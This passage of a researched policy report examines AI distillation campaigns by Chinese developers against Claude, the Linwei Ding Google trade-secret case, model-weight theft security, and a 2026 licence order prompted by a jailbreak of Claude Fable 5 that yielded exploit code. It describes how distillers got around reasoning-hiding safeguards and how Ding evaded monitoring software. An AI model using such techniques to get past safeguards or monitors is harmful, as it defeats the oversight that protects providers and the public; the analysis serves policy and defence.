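Those customers cannot all find legal chips in China, so the rule may increase smuggling. For Washington, a smuggled server is worse than a rented one because BIS cannot inspect it or have it switched off. The rule will still reduce China's computing power if smugglers can replace only part of what its companies used to rent. Such a shortfall is likely for the largest clusters, whose racks are hard to smuggle, but less likely for a few hundred ordinary servers.

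## Distillation campaigns against American models

A Chinese developer that is short of chips can shift some of its computing work to an American company's chips through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Most of the public evidence about this comes from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models and does not sell access to them in China.

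### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Distilling takes three steps:

1. The developer chooses prompts, such as programming tasks that the student often fails. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, says that getting good prompts is often the hardest part.
2. It collects the teacher's answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get the teacher to write that out, and throws away the poor ones.
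3. It trains the student to predict the saved text one token at a time, which developers call supervised fine-tuning.

A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts.

Distillation saves computing mainly on reinforcement learning, the usual way to teach a model to reason. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times and learns from its scores, and producing the attempts takes most of the computing. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that a score is a single number for a whole attempt, while a teacher model can correct the student model at every token.

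Training the student can be very cheap. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that much text takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

An H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in about 540 hours, for roughly $1,100 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took more than 4,000 times as many operations.

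Distillation does not replace that pre-training, because the student model must already have learned the language and most of the subject. It can replace only part of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, describes fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers as the start of a long process. He thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning. He also thinks it helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead.

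### What experiments have measured

DeepSeek tested distillation by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own model, R1. The table gives these models' scores on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science), as Epoch AI reports them.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
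| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1, which has 671 billion total parameters. Epoch AI estimates that distilled students needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given GPQA score, and that the saving on MATH was far larger. These benchmarks probably overstate the savings, since distilled models tend to do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of skills by several times. That would narrow, but not close, the tenfold gap in compute between the richest American developers and the poorer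 Chinese ones.

Distillers go to great lengths to get a teacher model's reasoning because it is much more useful for training than the answers alone. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% on school-level word problems after training on a teacher's full reasoning, but 6.1% after training on final answers alone. On MATH, the scores were 44.2% and 10.4%. Training on final answers probably also taught the student to answer without working through the problem, so the gap may exaggerate how much it learned from the reasoning.

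### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns to the developers through internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

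Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter to its next large model. It was not trivial for a small model, though. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes distilling models of up to 32 billion parameters with sets of 17,000 and 114,000 examples. Lambert took the other two developers more seriously, guessing in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that they had collected 150–400 billion tokens between them, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

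Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, described much larger campaigns by seven developers. The five with published counts add up to about 190 million exchanges:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
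| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models, according to Anthropic. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did something stranger. They secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot showed those customers Claude's replies as if they came from its own model. Both companies saved exchanges for training. (One request that DeepSeek forwarded contained working credentials for a Russian government database.)

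Forwarding customers' requests supplies good prompts and makes distillation harder to spot. In February Anthropic could look for thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill, but forwarded requests are as varied as ordinary use because real customers wrote them. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought some of its transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic could not have detected this by watching for requests from SenseTime, because other people had made the requests.

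### Why counting requests is not enough

The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Alibaba averaged about 6,000 if it used 25,000 accounts for its 151 million exchanges from May to July. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic told two senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Dividing by the 3,500 accounts mentioned in Anthropic's September report would give about 43,000 exchanges each, but that figure counts accounts on the busiest day, and one of Alibaba's two main pools alone held nearly 5,000.

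Daily rates give a fairer comparison:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

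An account that sends 860 requests a day averages one every 100 seconds around the clock. That would be remarkable for someone chatting, but a programmer running several coding agents could easily match it. Moonshot's accounts sent six requests a day, so a limit low enough to catch them would also catch nearly every paying customer. Distillers can also respond to a limit by opening more accounts. If Anthropic had capped each account at 50 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 60,000 accounts to maintain its peak rate.

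Volume limits therefore make distillation more expensive but don't stop it. The provider also has to work out quickly which accounts belong together, because at Alibaba's peak rate, collecting 114,000 examples would take less than an hour.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since late 2024. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) argues that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness",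 which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns.

The agencies list the models they say each company used and roughly when, but they give little evidence. They include no logs or sample requests that would let an outsider check the claims. Their footnote on DeepSeek's costs cites DeepSeek's own technical report. They rightly call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

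Some details are also hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies name GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for R1 and V3, but DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, months before either teacher was released. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3. They also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Lambert had concluded from the release dates that Fable 5 probably had no effect on it. The agencies may have classified evidence that settles this, but they have made none public. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

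The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had dismissed a similar White House claim in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

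### Defences and their cost to honest users

Providers can check who opens an account. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, a requirement that also burdens honest users. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how resellers get around such checks with forged IDs, deepfakes and real people recruited in poorer countries.

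Providers also run classifiers, programs that look for signs of distillation in the traffic. Anthropic blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident of a match, but has not published how often it is wrong. The best evidence that safeguards have an effect is Anthropic's account of Zhipu's attempt to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

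Hiding the reasoning should help more, because student models learn little from answers alone. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and newer versions stop some accounts from editing the earlier conversation, a common way to make it reveal the full text. Distillers have kept looking for ways around these limits. One tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and it used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still learned something useful from the summaries that commercial models provide.

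Another defence is to alter the reasoning so that people can follow it but student models learn little from it. *Trace Rewriting* reports that this cut the small Qwen student's score on word problems from 74.9% to 13.6%. Allouah and colleagues show that such results may be too optimistic, because most tests assume that the student gives every example equal weight, while a real distiller would concentrate on the useful ones. When their students did so, accuracy rose by roughly 50% relative to the standard test, even against the best defences. One of these defences made text generation take 2.9 times as long, and the researchers' own faster method made it take 1.6 times as long. They also found that a rewriting defence could make the reasoning significantly less readable.

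Measures against distillation can also make answers slower or less informative for honest users. Lambert recalls that prominent early research on reasoning used Gemini's visible reasoning, which Google soon hid, probably for fear of distillation. The three agencies' proposal to subtly alter answers for suspected distillers is more troubling. If a provider wrongly suspected a customer, that customer could receive worse code or analysis and have no way of knowing. Asking the customer for identification would be slower, but it would give them a chance to correct the mistake.

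Sharing information has fewer drawbacks for customers. A distiller that spreads its requests across Claude, GPT and Gemini may look ordinary to each provider but stand out when the three compare records. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and The Edge Singapore reports that the leading American developers have begun sharing information with one another. None has published measurements of the effect. The indicators should cover the accounts and networks behind a campaign, since sharing customers' prompts would create a privacy problem.

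### What payment records add

In the chip cases, bank records could connect a buyer in China to an American seller, but payments for Claude rarely do. Chinese users usually go through resellers known as transfer stations, which run pools of accounts and forward requests from servers abroad. As Qian explains, the user pays the reseller in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, often 70–90% below the official price. The reseller then pays Anthropic with other people's cards, some of them stolen, or divides one flat-rate subscription among many users. Anthropic sees a card, a billing address and perhaps a complaint from the card's real owner.

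These records are still useful for grouping accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and timing, which helped show that they were working together. Alibaba's first pool used virtual cards, which are card numbers that a payment company issues online. Investigators could ask that company, which should know who funded the cards. But the payment that could be used to identify the developer is probably recorded by WeChat or Alipay in China, where American investigators are unlikely to get the records.

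Grouping also has limits, because the same resellers serve students, hobbyists and companies. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Developers in China claim that resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Qian could not verify how common this is, but Anthropic's later account of SenseTime describes a developer buying such transcripts.

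### Does the chip shortage cause distillation?

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls distillation a loophole that lets China get around the chip controls. Anthropic agrees that distillation undermines the controls, but adds that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls also limit it.

That limit only weakly constrains fine-tuning. By the usual formula, training a model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro on 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax, would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. The 758 H100s that a Chinese company can rent in one foreign data centre without a licence could do this in under five days. The distiller needs no chips of its own to produce the teacher's answers, because the American provider generates them. The controls have more effect on the pre-training and reinforcement learning that the student also needs.

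Lambert thinks the chip shortage encourages distillation. A Chinese developer with money but too few chips can buy a stronger model's answers, and he considers it far easier to get access to a banned model than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips. But he also calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and Hugging Face cites one report in which distillation took about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Companies with plenty of chips therefore have a reason to distil too.

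The size of the campaigns also suggests that chip scarcity is not the main cause of distillation. If it were, the developers with the fewest chips should distil the most, but the largest campaign was run by Alibaba, a cloud company whose buying arm had prepaid suppliers billions of dollars. This is weak evidence, because larger companies would probably distil more anyway. Still, selling China more chips seems unlikely to end distillation as long as American models are better and their answers are cheap.

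### Is it theft?

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that it has consistently supported export controls. It also accused Alibaba while preparing to go public, when, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out, investors had reason to ask whether Anthropic's lead was defensible. Its counts may still be right, but Anthropic chose what to publish, and nobody outside the company has audited the attributions. It could let an independent examiner compare a sample of the logs with its conclusions.

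Critics also see some hypocrisy in the accusations, because Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The settlement makes it awkward for Anthropic to accuse others of "theft", but it has no bearing on whether Alibaba used fake accounts.

Distillation is legally easier to call a breach of contract than theft, because the customer gets answers that the provider chose to send, whereas someone who steals the weights takes the model itself. For years, providers have banned customers from using outputs to train competing models, but Lambert says they took no action against smaller developers who did it. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are enough to deal with large state-backed campaigns. Using stolen cards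 or false identities, however, is fraud regardless of what the answers are used for.

Nobody has publicly measured how much Claude contributed to any Chinese model. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report includes no scores. A convincing test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without. Only the accused developers could run this test on their own models, though Anthropic could publish its experiments on an open model. Even if American providers blocked every distiller, developers could still train on other models' answers. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from, and that open models may be easier to learn from.

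### Congress and the Entity List

The White House set out its position on 23 April 2026 in a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had considered the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which it approved by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would have the government publish a list of foreign companies that extract American models and would authorise sanctions against them, including adding them to the Entity List. The Center for Data Innovation supports the idea but thinks the bill's definition of extraction is too broad, because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Providers write those terms, so they would partly decide who could be sanctioned. Congress could narrow the bill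 by also requiring fraud or deliberate evasion of access controls.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). A milder bill from October would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards within 180 days, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three China measures to the annual defence bill, but these cover chips and chipmaking equipment.

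The Commerce Department had put no company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A listing might not do much to deter distillation. SenseTime has been on the list since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025, both for other reasons, and Anthropic says both later distilled Claude.

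## Theft of model weights and trade secrets

An employee or a hacker inside a provider's network can steal a model's weights or the designs behind it, which a distiller cannot. The best-documented theft so far is of designs. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while trying to start a business in China.

### How the files left Google

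Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu, and on 21 May he began uploading Google's files to a personal account. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. At the trial, which The Wire China covered, a member of Google's security team explained that pasting the text removed the authors' names and folder details that Google's monitoring software looked for. The software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day.

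Ding did this for about a year. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 confidential files. By the trial, the total was over 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets. According to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

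Google first became suspicious in early December 2023, when Ding uploaded another 66 files. An investigator called him in China on December 8. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Checking the older upload logs would have revealed the earlier files, many of which had names matching the internal codenames of Google's chips. Google evidently had those logs, because it found the files within days once it had another reason to look.

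Ding had also given his door badge to an intern, who swiped it so that he would appear to be in the office. According to the indictment, Google's systems were supposed to raise an alert when someone's badge and laptop were in different places. They raised none while Ding's badge was in California and his laptop was in China.

On 24 November 2023, Ding presented his new company, Zhisuan, at an investor event in Beijing, with a slide that offered to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. The organisers published his name and biography the next day. About five weeks after the event, an outsider whose identity is not public told Google about it, and Google cut off Ding's access within an hour. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. A routine search of Chinese start-up sites for the names of Google's chip engineers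 could have found him a month earlier.

### Who was to fund the start-ups

Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. Potential investors heard that he also owned 20% of the company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Before Ding arrived, the Chinese payments company Ant Group had invested in Rongshu for its data-encryption technology.

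In early 2023 Ding and Yuan planned a supercomputer for training language models and hired consultants to help them raise $5–8 million. The consultants arranged meetings with IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, but none of them invested. Sinovation wanted more detail about how the technology would work, which suggests that mentioning Google on a slide was not enough to raise money.

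Ding then left Rongshu and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme run by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive. MiraclePlus normally pays $300,000 for 7% of each company it accepts. It asked for references, and prosecutors say Ding created an email account in the name of a Google vice-president who had never met him. The day before MiraclePlus was due to phone the supposed vice-president, Ding downloaded a voice changer. If MiraclePlus had called Google's switchboard instead, it would have exposed the lie and probably alerted Google.

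Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 giving a MiraclePlus affiliate its 7%. He had also told Lu that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would put in 10 million yuan, and would provide computing power and project support if Lu took part in some form. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

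MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. That could be consistent with the signed agreement if MiraclePlus never transferred the money, since Google locked Ding out less than six weeks later. The sanctions give Chinese funds that want American investors a reason to check where a founder's technology came from.

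### A conviction that shrank

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. The defence argued that the files were personal notes of limited value, and its expert found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone. On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for less than three hours.

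On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts, but the theft convictions stood. Ding had courted state-owned customers and applied to a Shanghai government programme for returning talent only in late 2023, after he had finished copying the files at issue. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" between September and December, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence did not show what he had intended when he took the files.

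Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, almost exactly the term a California court had given a chip smuggler in June. He also ordered two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* lists the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, lists it as $2,500.

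The judge's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile, although copying can be persistent and still badly planned. In August he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". The government is appealing the acquittal, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

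### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest known cases are leaks of less closely guarded models. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

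The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. The owner may not notice the copying or may not disclose it, and an intelligence service that had a copy would keep quiet about it. KQED reported that no rule in force required developers to publicly disclose incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments. Listed American companies must tell investors about a cyberattack they consider material, but the attorney general can allow a delay on national-security grounds. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the public found out only the following year.

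A stolen model would also be hard to recognise from the outside, because a Chinese model that answered like Claude could have been distilled from Claude rather than stolen.

A small calculation shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose that someone thought there was a 20% chance that a theft had occurred, and that the public would have heard about one in five such thefts. Having heard nothing, that person should lower the estimate only to

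(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17%

If the public would have heard about four in five thefts, the estimate would fall to 5%. The Ding case supports the lower discovery rate, because Google took 19 months to find out about Ding's first upload even though he was promoting himself on stage.

### The cost of a training run in one file

Ding's documents would have been useful only to a company with a great many chips and engineers who could apply them, whereas model weights are a finished product. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, points out that a thief could get much of a model's capability without paying for its development, and could run it without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts of a Chinese state-sponsored group in 2025 after the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, but a provider cannot ban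 hackers from using a stolen copy of its model.

A training run of 10^26 operations needs 32,500 H100s for 90 days. That is about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, before counting any experiments. The resulting model weights fit on a single drive, while the servers needed to produce them would weigh roughly 500 tonnes.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, gives an idea of the size of a large model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?* Anyone can download it, so nobody needs to steal it, but a closed model of the same size would make a file just as large. At one byte per parameter that is 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying it takes

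2.8 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits a second = 22,400 seconds ≈ 6.2 hours

A thief could start after the staff went home and finish before they came back.

### What a cap on outgoing data would do

A developer can slow the theft of model weights by keeping them on a network with few exits and limiting how much data can leave each day. The time needed to steal the weights is then the file size divided by the daily limit. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one byte halves that time, usually with some loss of quality.

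| Limit on outgoing data | 2.8 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 6.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 28 days | 14 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | about 9 months | about 4.6 months |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 7.7 years | 3.8 years |

The cap on outbound data only delays theft, so someone also has to detect it. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who went undetected for as long as Ding did could have taken the whole 2.8-terabyte file twice.

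Caps are easiest to apply to unreleased models, because little data needs to leave. A popular model sends out far more text. If one in 20 of DeepSeek's 155 trillion daily tokens was output, at about four bytes each, the service sent out 31 terabytes a day, or 11 times the size of the file in the example. A single limit high enough for the whole service would therefore be too high to stop a theft.

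Limits on each server would work better. Suppose a server normally outputs 10,000 tokens a second, which is about 3.5 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled one server and hid pieces of the weights in its traffic would need more than two years to extract them all. A thief who controlled 100 servers would need about eight days, but would have many more chances of being caught.

A network limit does not stop an employee who walks out with a drive, or an administrator who can raise the limit. It also would not have stopped Ding, whose documents were tiny compared with model weights. A useful training method might fit on one page, and an engineer can remember it and use it in a new job. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that it covered documents but not what a person knew after leaving.

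### Security levels and the laboratories

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which is still the usual yardstick. It catalogued 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine groups, as Sarah A, in *The AI in APT*, recounts. RAND also defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what the attacker can spend |
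|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

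In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, gives leading developers in general about the same rating. Brianna Rosen, a former senior official at the National Security Council, told the newspaper that the two companies did not fully meet even level 3, which was well below what they would need against a state such as China. A summary by the Israeli news site Ynet includes her comments and says the report contained no evidence of a successful theft by Chinese hackers.

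These ratings come from two anonymous sources. The assessments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies fell short on something basic, such as limiting how many staff have access, or on an expensive measure that would matter only against a spy agency.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was starting to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights, and that its protections were not meant to stop states that specifically targeted it. According to Ynet, the company has since put off training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the computers its developers use. The delay is the most convincing of these steps because it sets Anthropic back against its competitors. OpenAI told the Financial Times only that model security was a main priority and that it used several layers of protection, including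 AI tools.

Anthropic also says that defending models against states requires government help. This position is self-interested, since the government would pay some of the cost, but it is reasonable because a company cannot be expected to find every foreign agent on its staff without access to classified intelligence.

### Do chip controls encourage theft?

If chips are scarce, a model that someone else has already trained is worth more. A smuggled server in China costs at least twice its American price, so a training run that costs $140 million in the United States might cost a Chinese developer $280 million. Suppose an attempted theft costs $10 million, RAND's figure for a routine state operation. If success would save $140 million, the attempt breaks even with a 7% chance of success. If it would save $280 million, the attempt breaks even with a chance of just under 4%. By this estimate,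 theft would be attractive even without the controls, and the controls make it somewhat more attractive.

Little direct evidence shows that the export controls have led to more attempts to steal model weights or trade secrets. No thefts of weights have been confirmed, so nobody can check whether attempts increased after 2022. Ding's first upload came five months before the October 2022 controls, so they cannot explain why he started. The distillation campaigns show that Chinese developers want the capabilities of American models, but distillation also gives them a cheaper and less risky way than theft to get some of those capabilities.

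The same scarcity limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, but how much depends heavily on the purpose. The 2.8 trillion parameters would fit in the memory of five H100 servers or two B300 servers. Two B300 servers would cost less than $7 million even at the highest Chinese asking price of November 2026. An intelligence agency that wanted the model for hacking could easily find those servers.

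Offering a stolen model to the public would take many chips. Serving DeepSeek's daily traffic would need about 12,000 H100s if the model were small, with 13 billion active parameters, and more than 90,000 if it had eight times as many. China has that many chips, but a developer would have to divert them from its own models. It could rent some abroad, but it would then have to put the stolen weights on another company's machines, where someone might recognise them. The chip controls therefore do much more to protect American companies' sales from a stolen model than to protect anyone from a spy agency that has one. Export rules on the weights themselves do not help here, because a thief would ignore the licence requirement.

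Good open-weight models reduce the value of theft, because a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one. For hacking, that advantage was still large in July 2026. British and American government institutes tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser component. It never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

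Woodward and Rogoyski rightly warn that ordinary customers would not get the same results, because the institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards. But a thief would switch them off too, so this is the right comparison for judging what a stolen copy is worth. Woodward and Rogoyski also see the gap narrowing. If that continues, a stolen model will lose its advantage sooner, and a thief will have to steal the next one to regain it.

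Open models do the least to reduce the incentive to steal a closed model when the closed model can do something that no open one can. In December 2026, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. A foreign intelligence service would obviously want a model that could make such discoveries, whatever the price of chips.

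## The June 2026 licence order on two Claude models

People abroad can use an AI model without obtaining its weights, by sending requests to its developer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated such use as an export for the first time. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

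Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

### The jailbreak and the letter

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

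Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

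The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed only routine defensive work. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

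Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. But if the results are right, Chinese hackers could get whatever blocking Fable denied them from a Chinese model, at least for this technique. Officials may have worried more about what the next jailbreak would unlock. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills.

### Which legal powers Commerce used

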